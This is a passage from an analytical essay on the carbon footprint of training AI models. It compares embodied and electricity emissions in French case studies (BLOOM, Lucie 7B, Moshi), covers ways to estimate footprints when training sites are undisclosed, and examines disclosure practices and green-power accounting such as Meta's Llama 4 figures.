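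A similar problem arises in choosing between machines. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025), a paper on charging supercomputer users for their emissions, discusses an argument by Bashir and colleagues that trying to minimise embodied emissions can increase the total. Nobody can undo the emissions from making an existing machine, so they recommend using the one with the lowest operational emissions. The paper argues in response that keeping old machines in use longer reduces the number of new ones needed. It therefore proposes assigning more of the manufacturing emissions to a machine's early years, which makes older machines more attractive. This disagreement doesn't affect a choice between two sites with identical hardware, because the embodied emissions are the same at both.

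A cleaner grid also cannot reduce the total below M, which is 32 tonnes for the example run. Moving the run from Poland to Sweden divides the total by 11.5, but even emission-free electricity in Sweden would divide it by only a further 2.75.

The percentage reduction in the total footprint equals the percentage cut in carbon intensity multiplied by (1 − embodied share). Halving the carbon intensity of electricity would therefore reduce the run's footprint by 48% in Poland and 32% in Sweden. To get the footprint below 32 tonnes, a developer has to use fewer GPU-hours, or hardware that lasts longer, is idle less often or comes from cleaner factories.

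## Three training projects in France

On a grid as clean as France's, hardware manufacturing should make up a large part of a training run's footprint. Three detailed assessments of French projects support this, with manufacturing's share ranging from 22% to 46%. Two of the projects, BLOOM (2022) and Lucie 7B (main training in late 2024), are language models trained on the public supercomputer Jean Zay. The third is Moshi, a speech model that Kyutai developed on a commercial cluster in Paris.

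| | BLOOM | Lucie 7B | Moshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Final training | Final training | Whole development project |
| GPU-hours | 1.08 million (A100) | 0.57 million (H100) | 3.26 million (H100) |
| Carbon intensity used (g/kWh) | 57 | 21.7 | 41 |
| Total emissions (tonnes) | 50.5 | 21.1 | 319 |
| Embodied share | 22% | 46% | 33% |

The shares differ mainly because the three teams used different carbon intensities for French electricity. If all three had used Ember's figure of 41 g/kWh, the shares would be 28%, 32% and 33%.

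### BLOOM

BLOOM's hardware is now two generations old, so its assessment is mainly of historical interest. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, made the first attempt to include hardware manufacture in the footprint of a large language model. Their total covers the final training run, which occupied 384 A100 GPUs in 48 servers for 118 days:

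| Part of the footprint | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active computing | 433 | 24.7 | 49% |
| Idle consumption | 257 | 14.6 | 29% |
| Manufacture | – | 11.2 | 22% |
| **Total** | **690** | **50.5** | |

They estimated the energy used for active computing by multiplying the GPU-hours by the A100's rated 400 watts. They could not track power draw throughout the run, but had observed the GPUs working at nearly full capacity. They left out the CPUs, which draw about a fortieth as much power.

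"Idle consumption" here means the electricity the cluster would have drawn without running the training code. To estimate it, the team measured the power draw of Jean Zay's A100 section in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Having the servers on but idle added 64 kilowatts, and training BLOOM added another 109, for a total of 200. Idle power was therefore 91 kilowatts, and multiplying this by the hours of training gives the 257 MWh.

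The two electricity figures both count the GPUs' idle power, once as part of their rated power and again in the 64 kilowatts for idle servers. If the whole section drew 200 kilowatts throughout the run, it used about 564 MWh, not 690. If an idle A100 draws 85 watts, as Falk and colleagues estimate, this double counting explains about three quarters of the difference, and the rest suggests that the GPUs ran somewhat below their rated power. With 564 MWh, the total falls from 50.5 to 43 tonnes and the embodied share rises to 26%.

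Emissions from manufacture were harder to estimate. Luccioni and colleagues found no figure for the exact server, so they used 2,500 kg, the figure for a similar model by the same maker, HPE. This gave 7.6 tonnes for the servers, on top of the 3.6 for the GPUs. Both totals are based on a six-year life and 85% utilisation, values that came from IDRIS, the computing centre that runs Jean Zay. They left out network switches and cooling equipment because they lacked data.

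The carbon intensity of 57 g/kWh comes from a 2020 publication and is probably too low for 2022, when French nuclear output was low. A higher value would raise BLOOM's total emissions and lower the share due to hardware manufacture.

Even so, the French grid greatly reduced BLOOM's emissions. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model of almost the same size, emitted 502 tonnes from active computing, about 20 times as much as BLOOM. The carbon intensity of GPT-3's grid, 429 g/kWh, accounts for a factor of 7.5, and GPT-3's higher electricity use accounts for the remaining factor of 2.7. GPT-3 would have emitted about 67 tonnes on BLOOM's grid.

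BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, used 3.46 million GPU-hours in all, and the final run caused only 37% of the project's emissions from active computing. Luccioni and colleagues put the whole project at about 124 tonnes, including idle consumption and manufacture. That total seems to be wrong, because it adds the project's 73.3 tonnes for idle consumption and manufacture to the final run's 50.5 tonnes, which already include both. Adding the 73.3 tonnes to the project's 66.3 tonnes for active computing gives about 140 tonnes.

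The 50.5 tonnes for the final run also differ from the 81 tonnes reported in *BLOOM*, the model's own paper. Both totals include about 25 tonnes for active computing, so the difference must come from idle consumption or hardware manufacture.

### Lucie 7B

Léobet and colleagues estimated a year's emissions for Jean Zay's H100 section, which has 1,456 GPUs in 364 servers, and divided them by the GPU-hours the section delivers in a year. The Lucie training run's share was about 5%.

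| Source of emissions | Manufacture (tonnes) | Lifetime (years) | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing servers | 748 | 10 | 74.8 |
| Storage | 541 | 9 | 60.1 |
| Cooling system | 612 | 20 | 30.6 |
| Power equipment | 268 | 25 | 10.7 |
| Refrigerant leaks and diesel | – | – | 18.0 |
| **Manufacture and related flows** | **2,169** | | **194.2** |
| **Electricity** | | | **223.5** |

Monitored electricity consumption over the last 273 days of 2025, scaled to a full year, comes to 10,299 MWh including cooling. The electricity footprint is this amount multiplied by RTE's 2024 carbon intensity of 21.7 g/kWh. The annual total is about 417.5 tonnes, with 46% from manufacture and related flows and 54% from electricity. Dividing the total by 11.39 million GPU-hours gives 36.7 g per GPU-hour. Lucie's 574,564 GPU-hours therefore come to 21.1 tonnes, with about 9.8 from manufacture and related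 flows and about 11.3 from electricity.

The GPU-hours are well documented, but they are easy to misjudge from public announcements. GENCI, the public body that funds France's national supercomputers, mentions 512 GPUs over three months in its announcement *New milestone for the French AI flagship, Jean Zay* (2024). If all of them had trained Lucie continuously, the run would have taken about 1.1 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the actual number.

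Few assessments of training count this much equipment. The computing servers account for only 39% of the manufacturing emissions, and counting them alone would have given an embodied share of 25%. The assessment leaves out the building, but its construction is already written off under the usual accounting because it is over 50 years old. Preparing the training text took about 15,000 more CPU-hours and added less than 20 kg of emissions.

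More importantly, Léobet and colleagues left out failed runs and the experiments that preceded the final run, so 21.1 tonnes understates the emissions from developing Lucie. Their electricity figure is also an average over all users of the H100 section, and a large training run probably draws more power per GPU. If Lucie had used 1.2 kWh per GPU-hour instead of the average of 0.90, its electricity would have emitted 15 tonnes instead of 11.

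The assessment gives no credit for waste heat, although Jean Zay supplies about 6,500 MWh a year to a district heating network. The H100 section uses 47% of the site's electricity, so its share would be about 3,060 MWh. If this heat replaced natural gas at 200 g/kWh, it would avoid about 610 tonnes a year, more than the section's entire footprint. The saving would be much smaller if the network's other heat sources were low-carbon. Because a credit would depend almost entirely on what the heat replaced, there is good reason to report it separately.

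### Testing the 46% share

Léobet and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how sensitive their results are to the assumed lifetimes. Their published figures are detailed enough to do so, and to vary several other choices:

| Change to the assessment | Embodied share |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Refrigerant and diesel counted as operational | 42% |
| Half of the storage assigned to the rest of Jean Zay | 42% |
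| Cooling and power overheads divided in proportion to electricity use | 44% |
| Six-year life for computing servers | 52% |
| Four-year life for computing servers | 58% |
| RTE's life-cycle carbon intensity (30.2 g/kWh) | 38% |
| Ember's life-cycle carbon intensity (41 g/kWh) | 32% |
| Ember's value, a four-year life, and refrigerant and diesel counted as operational | 40% |

The carbon intensity needs correcting first, because 21.7 g/kWh counts only direct emissions and therefore overstates the share due to hardware manufacture. Using either life-cycle value brings that share below 40%.

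The 18 tonnes of refrigerant and diesel also sit on the wrong side if the aim is to isolate manufacture.

IDRIS uses its servers intensively for five to six years and then keeps them in lighter service for several more. The H100 section opened in 2024, so nobody knows yet whether its servers will last ten years. Even if they do, spreading their manufacturing emissions evenly over ten years assigns as much to the years of light use as to the years of heavy use. If the servers delivered half as many GPU-hours a year in their last four years, each of the first six should be assigned about 94 tonnes instead of 75, which would raise manufacture's share to 49%.

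The assessment's figure for storage looks too high. It assigns 39 petabytes of hard disks to the H100 section, but the trade publication HPCwire lists 39 petabytes for all of Jean Zay, which also has more than 2,200 older GPUs. Other users presumably store data on those disks too. The figures for cooling and power equipment may have the same problem, since they come unchanged from a 2020 study of the site, done before the H100s arrived.

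The figure for overhead electricity, by contrast, may be too low. The H100 section uses 53% of the electricity for computing and storage at Jean Zay, but the assessment assigns it only 31% of the electricity for cooling and power conditioning. This is described as a proportional share, but a proportional share would be 53%. The lower figure may still be right, because the H100 servers use direct water cooling, which needs less electricity than air cooling. The developers' paper gives the same PUE of 1.21 for this section, whereas the figures for the whole site work out at 1.36.

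A third is therefore a reasonable central figure for the embodied share at Jean Zay, and 29% to 40% is a plausible range. The lower end uses Ember's carbon intensity and counts refrigerant and diesel as operational emissions. The upper end also assumes a shorter server life of four years. Manufacture is a large part of the footprint throughout this range, but the published finding that it emits nearly as much as electricity depends on using the direct carbon intensity.

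### Why Llama 2 7B is a poor comparison

Meta's Llama 2 7B is about the same size as Lucie, and its published training footprint is 31 tonnes. Lucie's assessed footprint is about a third lower, but estimates for Lucie vary too much to establish that its training was a third cleaner. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), the developers' paper, lists an earlier estimate for Lucie, 12.85 tonnes, beside Llama 2's figure. That estimate multiplies 500,000 GPU-hours by GENCI's coefficient of 25.7 g per GPU-hour. The later assessment used more GPU-hours and a higher coefficient, which together raise the result by 64%.

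Léobet and colleagues decline to compare Lucie's footprint with Llama 2's. The 31 tonnes reported for Llama 2 cover only electricity, while nearly half of Lucie's 21 tonnes come from hardware manufacture and related flows. The two models also trained on different grids, different generations of GPU and different amounts of text.

A rough calculation using the same carbon intensity for both models suggests that the reported totals are misleading. Meta used 385 g/kWh for its first LLaMA models. If it used a similar value for Llama 2 7B, that model's 31 tonnes correspond to about 81 MWh of electricity. Lucie's share of Jean Zay's electricity was about 520 MWh, which would have produced 200 tonnes of emissions at 385 g/kWh. Part of the gap may exist because Meta counted only the GPUs. But Lucie's GPUs alone, at their rated 700 watts, would have used about 400 MWh and produced 155 tonnes, still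 five times as much as Llama 2 7B.

Lucie probably used several times as much electricity as Llama 2 7B, but its total emissions are lower because French electricity is less carbon-intensive. If Ember's figure of 41 g/kWh is used for the French grid instead, Lucie's total rises to 31 tonnes, the same as Llama 2 7B's.

### Moshi

The 319 tonnes for Moshi cover nine months of research, from the first experiments to the tests for the final paper. Kyutai gave López-Rauhut and colleagues detailed logs of 3,534 training runs, along with total figures for the language model on which it built Moshi. The project used 3.26 million GPU-hours, divided roughly as follows:

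| Stage | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Designing the model and tuning its settings | 71% |
| Debugging and failed runs | 14% |
| Ablation studies and safety analyses | 11% |
| Final training | under 4% |

In an ablation study, researchers retrain a model with one component changed or removed to measure how much that component contributes. Moshi's ablations and safety analyses took about three times as much computing as training the version that Kyutai released. Final training's share of the computing was unusually low, partly because Moshi was a new kind of system with few established methods. For the more conventional language model inside it, final training took 15% of the GPU-hours.

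Using the same figures per GPU-hour as the example run, electricity accounts for 214 tonnes and manufacture for 105. The estimate of 5.23 GWh for electricity use is therefore probably high too. If the cluster had drawn as little per GPU-hour as Jean Zay's H100 section, electricity would have accounted for only 121 tonnes, and manufacture's share of the total would have been 47%.

The assessment excludes data collection, disposal of the hardware and use of the finished model. It also does not account for Kyutai renting extra servers at an unspecified location for three months, which could matter more than any of the other omissions. For example, if a tenth of the project's electricity had come from the average US grid instead of the French one, total emissions would have been 179 tonnes (56%) higher.

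### Moving Moshi to other countries

López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated the emissions Moshi's electricity would have caused in different countries, using Ember's average carbon intensities for 2024 and a PUE of 1.25 throughout. The results range from 183 tonnes in Sweden to 3,200 in Poland, with 213 in France, 2,010 in the United States, and about 2,900 in both Australia and China.

Including the 105 tonnes for manufacture, the total is 288 tonnes in Sweden and about 3,305 in Poland, the same ratio of 11.5 as for the example run. For a project of Moshi's size, moving from Poland to France would have cut emissions by nearly 3,000 tonnes, and moving from France to Sweden would have cut them by only another 30.

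The team also varied four of its assumptions. The table gives some of the results, with the embodied share worked out for each:

| Assumption | Total (tonnes) | Change | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 319 | – | 33% |
| Average GPU load of 50% instead of 95% | 261 | −18% | 40% |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.25 | 293 | −8% | 36% |
| PUE of 1.40 | 344 | +8% | 31% |
| Hardware life of 3 years instead of 4 | 354 | +11% | 40% |
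| Hardware life of 6 years | 284 | −11% | 25% |
| Utilisation of 40% instead of 60% | 371 | +17% | 43% |
| Life of 3 years and utilisation of 30% | 494 | +55% | 57% |
| Life of 8 years and utilisation of 100% | 245 | −23% | 13% |

Lifetime and utilisation matter most. Halving the utilisation doubles the embodied emissions, while halving the GPU load does not reduce the power drawn by the fans, memory and network cards. A well-run cluster is unlikely to reach the extremes in the last two rows, but they show how much of the result depends on hardware that was still in service when the team made its estimate.

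None of the tests in the table changes the carbon intensity of French electricity. Using RTE's direct intensity of 21.7 g/kWh would cut the total by 31%, to 219 tonnes, which is a bigger reduction than any of those tests produces. It would also raise the embodied share to 48%.

### What the grid explains and what the method explains

France's clean electricity is the reason manufacture matters in all three projects. With the same electricity use and hardware figures but the Polish grid's 612 g/kWh, the embodied share would be about 3% for each of them. The differences between the three French shares come mostly from method, as becomes clear when the assumptions are aligned one at a time:

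| Project | Published | With 41 g/kWh | With 41 g/kWh, servers only, 4-year life and 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 22% | 28% | 46% |
| Lucie 7B | 46% | 32% | 40% |
| Moshi | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When the same carbon intensity is used for all three projects, the shares due to hardware manufacture are within five percentage points of each other, but this agreement is partly luck. The BLOOM estimate leaves out storage and cooling equipment and assumes busy, long-lived servers. The Lucie estimate assumes even longer-lived servers but includes much more equipment. The Moshi estimate is based on shorter-lived, less busy servers, and its high electricity figure offsets the servers' larger embodied emissions.

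When hardware manufacture is counted the same way for all three projects, the manufacturing shares spread out again and their order reverses. The remaining differences come mostly from electricity use, which is 0.64 kWh per GPU-hour for BLOOM, 0.90 for Lucie and 1.60 for Moshi. BLOOM's figure is low partly because an A100 draws less power than an H100, and Moshi's is high partly because it is based on rated power rather than meter readings.

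The same choices affect the totals. The published footprint per GPU-hour is 37 g for Lucie and 98 g for Moshi, although both projects used H100s on the French grid. Using Ember's carbon intensity for Lucie raises its figure to 54 g. Of the remaining 44 g difference, about 29 g comes from Moshi's higher electricity use and 15 g from its higher manufacturing figure.

Moshi's published emissions total is 15 times Lucie's. Its emissions per GPU-hour were 2.7 times as high, and its GPU-hour count was 5.7 times as high because it covers the whole project. Moshi's final training took under 4% of those hours and so caused less than 13 tonnes of emissions, compared with 21 tonnes for Lucie's.

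## Estimating footprints when the training site is not disclosed

The BLOOM, Lucie 7B and Moshi teams all named a training site and described their machines. Most developers of large models publish neither the site nor the electricity used, so outsiders have to guess both to estimate a footprint. A bad guess about electricity use can make the estimate several times too high or too low, and a bad guess about the grid's carbon intensity can make it wrong by a factor of ten or more.

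### Filling in the gaps

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Machine Learning Training Keep Rising Evidencing Rebound Effect*, estimated the training footprints of 234 models. (Another version of the paper, *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, supplied the break-even value of 100 g/kWh for GPT-4 in the earlier comparison.) They started from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which had 897 entries in February 2025, and estimated each model's GPU-hours in one of two ways.

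For 131 models, the database gives the length of the training run and the number of graphics cards, and multiplying the two gives the GPU-hours. For another 103, it gives only the type of card and the total number of calculations in the run. Dividing the calculations by the card's peak speed gives the fewest GPU-hours the run could have taken. Real runs take longer, because cards wait for data and for each other. To find out how much longer, Morand and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 models that had the data for both, and found that cards typically reach about 27% of their peak speed:

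**GPU-hours = calculations in the run ÷ (calculations per hour at peak speed × 0.27)**

An A100 GPU can do at most 312 trillion calculations a second. At 27% of that rate, it does about 3 × 10¹⁷ an hour, so a run of 3 × 10²³ calculations would take about a million GPU-hours.

The 27% ratio works well on average but may not suit an individual model. Before fitting it, the team excluded 19 models with ratios below 10% or above 100%. The estimate for a model near either end of the accepted range could still be wrong by a factor of about three. These errors partly cancel across the full set. Assuming 20% or 35% instead of 27% changes the average carbon footprint by only 10 to 17%.

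The rest of the calculation is standard. The team assumed that GPUs and CPUs draw their full rated power, and used a PUE of 1.2 for every model since 2018. They used the carbon intensity of the average electricity mix in the developer's country. When a model had developers in several countries, they used the first country listed for the central estimate and the others for a range.

The country is the weakest of these assumptions, because an author's affiliation only shows where the author works, and the model may have been trained on rented GPUs in another country.

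### The GPT-4 estimate

GPT-4 shows how the pieces fit together. Morand and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained it for 57 million GPU-hours on A100s, and they use the average US mix because the authors work in the United States. The rates and the carbon intensity in this table follow from their totals:

| Quantity | GPT-4 estimate |
|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 57 million |
| Electricity per GPU-hour, including overheads | 0.58 kWh |
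| Electricity | 32.8 GWh |
| Carbon intensity | 372 g/kWh |
| Operational emissions | 12,200 tonnes |
| Embodied emissions per GPU-hour | 58 g |
| Embodied emissions | 3,300 tonnes |
| **Total** | **15,500 tonnes** |
| Embodied share | 21% |

The embodied figure of 58 g per GPU-hour is nearly twice the example run's 32 g, mostly because the team assumes that servers last three years and run at 50% utilisation, which gives each GPU only 13,140 useful hours. Multiplying those hours by 58 g gives about 760 kg per GPU, not far above the 679 kg for an H100 and its share of a DGX server. With a four-year life and 60% utilisation, GPT-4's embodied emissions would fall to about 2,100 tonnes and the embodied share to 14%.

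Morand and colleagues find their total close to a reference estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes. But the reference covers only electricity, so it is comparable to their electricity figure of 12,200 tonnes, which is near the bottom of the range rather than the top.

The amount of electricity used in training is no more certain than the grid that supplied it. Rottenberg and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.2 GWh for GPT-4, which would produce about 2,700 tonnes at the same carbon intensity. The 32.8 GWh figure is 4.6 times as high, so GPT-4's estimated footprint would vary by the same factor even if the location were known.

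### What happens when the country is wrong

The median embodied share across the models is 23%, within the range of 12% to 58% given earlier. The paper's text gives the share as "around a third", but the figures in its table give about a quarter, so the median is safer to quote.

Most of that variation comes from the national grids, which Morand and colleagues chose according to where the developers were based. Under this method, a developer in a country with clean electricity gets a high embodied share even if it trained its model on coal power elsewhere. The range is therefore a poor measure of how much real training runs differ.

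BLOOM can be used to test the method because its training site is known. The method gives 220 tonnes, compared with published values of 50 to 80. This is one of the largest errors Morand and colleagues found, and they attribute it to the assumed location and electricity mix.

Location probably explains only part of the gap. At the GPT-4 estimate's rates per GPU-hour, BLOOM's 1.08 million GPU-hours would come to about 623 MWh of electricity and 63 tonnes of embodied emissions. The other 157 tonnes would then imply a carbon intensity of about 250 g/kWh, several times France's. Using the 57 g/kWh from BLOOM's own assessment instead lowers the total to about 98 tonnes. On this rough reconstruction, the wrong grid adds some 120 tonnes, and different assumptions about the servers account for the rest of the gap.

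*Hugging Carbon*, a study of 5,227 models on Hugging Face, handles missing locations a little more cautiously. Wang and colleagues first look for a region or a carbon intensity in the model's documentation. If there is none, they infer the region from the developer's computing infrastructure or affiliation, and if that fails too, they use a world average of 445 g/kWh. They estimate the emissions from BLOOM's electricity at 25 tonnes, close to the published 24.7, presumably because the French site was public.

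They also tested their method on 292 models with published totals. After they removed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end, about 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published value and 82% within a factor of three. This is a decent result, but I expect the estimates to be less accurate for developers who publish nothing.

Models with a published total footprint are more likely to have a published training location too. Many of the published totals are estimates based on the hardware's rated power and the national average carbon intensity of electricity.

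Using the world average of 445 g/kWh can also overestimate the carbon intensity by much more than it underestimates it. The average is about a quarter too low for a run in Poland and nearly eleven times too high for one in France.

### Giving a range over plausible sites

When the site is unknown, a range over the places where the run could have happened is more honest than a single number. The developer's announcements, the cloud company it rents from and the regions where that company offers the right chips can all narrow the list. For GPT-4, with Morand and colleagues' figures for electricity and hardware, the results are:

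| Assumed grid | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Operational (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 35 | 1,100 | 4,400 | 74% |
| Half the US average | 192 | 6,300 | 9,600 | 34% |
| US average in the estimate | 372 | 12,200 | 15,500 | 21% |
| Missouri, August 2025 | 688 | 22,600 | 25,900 | 13% |

The carbon intensity of California's electricity was about half the US average in 2019, so the last three rows give a reasonable range for a run somewhere in the United States. Even when the country is known, the highest of these totals is 2.7 times the lowest. The Swedish row is relevant only if a foreign site is a serious possibility.

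A central estimate is harder to give for the embodied share than for emissions. If two sites are equally likely, the expected operational emissions are the electricity used multiplied by the average of the two carbon intensities. The embodied share doesn't average in this way. For the example run, it is 33% in France and 3% in Poland. These average to 18%, but the share at the average carbon intensity is 6%. Neither figure is correct for either country, so it is better to report the share for each site.

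### Trends are safer than single estimates

Errors about location matter less for estimating how footprints change over time. If the method assigns some models to grids dirtier than the ones they used and others to cleaner grids, and does so about equally in every year, the trend still appears in the estimates.

Morand and colleagues use their estimates mainly for this purpose. In one simulation, they recalculated the footprints of models released from 2019 onwards as if the carbon intensity of electricity had fallen by 25% a year, or 82% over six years. The footprints still rose, following much the same trend as without the cut.

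A 25% fall in carbon intensity offsets at most a 33% rise in electricity use, because 0.75 × 1.33 is 1. *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French telecoms regulator Arcep, cites an Epoch AI finding that the power needed to train models doubles every year. At that pace, emissions from electricity would grow by 50% a year even if carbon intensity fell by the simulated 25% a year. That fall also could not continue indefinitely, because Morand and colleagues put the cleanest grids at 15 to 20 g/kWh, and a grid that started at 372 g/kWh would reach 20 after about ten years.

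The simulation keeps each model's electricity use unchanged, so it tests whether cleaner grids could have offset the growth in training. It can't show that cleaner grids cause that growth. Nor is it a reason to avoid them, since moving a training run to a grid with 82% lower carbon intensity still cuts its operational emissions by 82%.

### Mistral: a French developer without French electricity

Mistral AI is based in France, so the developer's-country method would put its training on the French grid. However, the company's own *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) suggests that training took place elsewhere. It gives 20,400 tonnes for Mistral Large 2 and explains that such computing takes many GPUs, "often in regions with carbon-intensive electricity".

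The consultancy Carbone 4 made the assessment with support from ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Willison (2025), in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, a blog post named after the statement, reproduces the breakdown from Mistral's infographic:

| Part of the life cycle | Share of emissions |
|---|---|
| Making, transporting and disposing of servers | 11% |
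| Power for training and use | 85.5% |
| Users' own equipment | 3% |
| Model design, data-centre construction and network traffic | under 1% each |

If only servers and electricity are counted, hardware makes up 11.4% of the emissions. For the share to be that low on the French grid, at 41 g/kWh, the break-even carbon intensity would have to be about 5 g/kWh, half the lowest value among the five studies compared earlier. The breakdown therefore fits poorly with training on French electricity alone.

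However, the breakdown is not enough to identify another country. With break-even values between 10 and 100, the average carbon intensity could range from about 80 to 780 g/kWh. Mistral AI recommends location-based accounting, which uses the local grid's emissions, but it does not give the site, the electricity mix or a total for electricity. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* adds only that electricity is the main source of emissions and that hardware accounts for a significant share. Arcep lists the electricity use as not available and points out that nobody can check the key parameters from a news release.

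If the electricity had averaged 400 g/kWh, for example, the 85.5% would correspond to about 44 GWh. An outsider who knew how much electricity was used but assumed it was French would have calculated 1,800 tonnes for power instead of 17,400, and a total of less than 5,000 tonnes.

It is also unclear whether the 20,400 tonnes cover only training. Mistral AI presents them as the footprint of training "after 18 months of usage", while Arcep takes the 18 months to be the length of the training phase. The breakdown includes users' equipment and combines training with use, so the total probably covers both. Until the two are reported separately, Mistral's total can't be reliably compared with a training-only estimate such as GPT-4's.

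### Working backwards from published totals

Some developers publish the emissions and electricity use from training but not the site. Dividing the emissions by the electricity gives the carbon intensity they used, and this is worth doing before relying on either number.

Dividing a model's emissions by its energy use often just gives a national average. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,500 MWh of electricity and 1,354 tonnes of emissions for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The result, 387 g/kWh, is nearly the same as the US average, so it doesn't help identify which American grid supplied the power.

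Dividing emissions by energy can also reveal mistakes. The same list gives 14 tonnes and 356 MWh for the smallest LLaMA model, but 356 MWh is the LLaMA paper's figure for OPT. The paper gives 36 MWh for the smallest LLaMA model, which makes the carbon intensity 389 g/kWh. The wrong figure makes it 39 g/kWh, similar to that of French electricity.

A low figure may reflect the accounting method rather than a clean grid. Arcep warns that companies tend to prefer market-based figures, which count electricity under renewable contracts as free of emissions and so can be close to zero on any grid.

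### What developers disclose

Disclosure has become less common as models have become more commercial. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released from 2010 to early 2025. No developer published energy use or emissions before 2019. The share of each year's models released with these figures peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell sharply.

In May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' language models. Another 14% went to models whose developers had released enough information for an outside estimate, and 2% to models with direct figures. The 84% is a share of use on one platform in one month, although Arcep's summary gives what appears to be the same figure as a share of all AI models.

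Small developers rarely report emissions either. Hugging Face has had a field for emissions since 2022, but Wang and colleagues found it filled in for only 2,422 of more than two million entries.

Even a published total may leave out much of the footprint. According to Arcep, Meta's figure of about 9,000 tonnes for its largest Llama 3 model covers only the electricity used by the GPUs. Arcep cites a Carbone 4 estimate of 19,600 tonnes for the complete life cycle.

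### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act (Article 53 and Annex XI) requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, but not the training location. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) explains that a provider without measurements can estimate the energy from the computing resources.

Regulators can request this documentation, but the Act doesn't oblige providers to publish it. *VERA* (2026), which describes a tool for assessing language models against the Act, notes that a company using someone else's open model may be unable to observe the energy used to train it. The Act's other energy provisions call for technical standards on reporting resource use and encourage voluntary codes of conduct. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026), a legal analysis,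 criticises a gap in how the Act treats the energy that models consume in use.

Estimating a training run's carbon footprint requires knowing where it ran as well as how much energy it used. A regulator who knew only that a run had used 32.8 GWh could not tell whether its electricity had caused 1,100 tonnes of emissions, as it would in Sweden, or 20,000, as in Poland.

### What researchers want developers to report

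Morand and colleagues propose a standard table for every paper that introduces a model. It would contain:

- the training time, the type of card and the number of cards
- the server model, with its CPUs and memory
- how heavily the run used the hardware
- the type of data centre, its PUE and its country or state

This would remove most of the guesswork described above, with almost no effort from a developer who already has the information. However, the table includes the duration of training but not the dates, and the carbon intensity of a clean grid can change by a quarter in a year. It also leaves out the servers' expected lifetime and their utilisation over that lifetime, which cause most of the uncertainty in embodied emissions.

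Other proposals overlap with this one. Luccioni and colleagues want developers to report locations, electricity sources and the uncertainty of their measurements, and want location-based accounting to be mandatory. Morrison and colleagues ask for the PUE, the mix of power sources, the impact of development as well as the final run, and manufacturing data from GPU makers. Mistral AI suggests requiring developers to publish the total impact of training. That would help buyers compare models, but without the site and the electricity use, nobody could tell whether a low total came from efficient training or a clean grid.

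## Green power purchases and the effect of added demand

The average carbon intensity of the local grid may not be enough to determine what a training run emits. Many companies buy renewable electricity and count it against their consumption, which can reduce a run's reported operational emissions to zero on any grid. Even without such purchases, the power plants that meet the run's extra demand may be much dirtier or cleaner than the grid average.

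### Location-based and market-based figures

Most companies report emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a standards organisation. Its Scope 2 guidance, which covers purchased electricity, has required two figures since 2015. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the location-based figure uses the average carbon intensity of the grids where a company operates, and the market-based figure depends on the electricity the company has chosen to buy.

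Companies usually prove these purchases with certificates. The owner of a wind farm receives one for each megawatt-hour the farm generates, and can sell the certificate with the electricity or separately. The buyer may then count one megawatt-hour of its own consumption as wind power, regardless of which plants were supplying its site at the time.

Meta has published both figures for its Llama 4 models. The GPU-hours and emissions here are from the model card, as reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, and the electricity is the GPU-hours multiplied by the card's 700 watts:

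| | Scout | Maverick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU-hours (million) | 5.0 | 2.38 | 7.38 |
| Electricity (MWh) | 3,500 | 1,666 | 5,166 |
| Location-based emissions (tonnes) | 1,354 | 645 | 1,999 |
| Market-based emissions (tonnes) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 Model Card* quotes Meta's explanation that it has matched all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy since 2020. The reported zero therefore comes from company-wide purchases. Meta could have reported the same zero if it had trained the models on a coal-heavy grid and bought enough certificates.

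The location-based total is probably too low, because it counts only the GPU's rated power of 700 watts. At the example run's 1.6 kWh per GPU-hour and the same carbon intensity, the two models would have used 11.8 GWh and emitted about 4,570 tonnes.

### What a zero does to the embodied share

Meta's emissions figures cover only electricity. At the example run's 32 g per GPU-hour, manufacturing the hardware would add about 236 tonnes:

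| Figure used for electricity | Operational (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based, at 1.6 kWh per GPU-hour | 4,570 | 4,806 | 5% |
| Location-based, as published | 1,999 | 2,235 | 11% |
| Wind power at 12 g/kWh | 62 | 298 | 79% |
| Market-based, as published | 0 | 236 | 100% |

When operational emissions are zero, the embodied share is 100% by definition. It would still be 100% if the hardware's embodied emissions were half or twice as large, so it can't be used to estimate them.

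The 79% for wind shows that the zero also depends on using a direct emission factor rather than a life-cycle one.

Buying certificates for only part of the electricity also distorts the embodied share. If a developer bought certificates for 90% of the example run's electricity in Poland and applied the grid's average carbon intensity to the rest, the reported operational emissions would fall from 979 tonnes to 98, and the embodied share would rise from 3% to 25%, even though the same power plants had supplied the run.

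### Whether the purchases cut emissions

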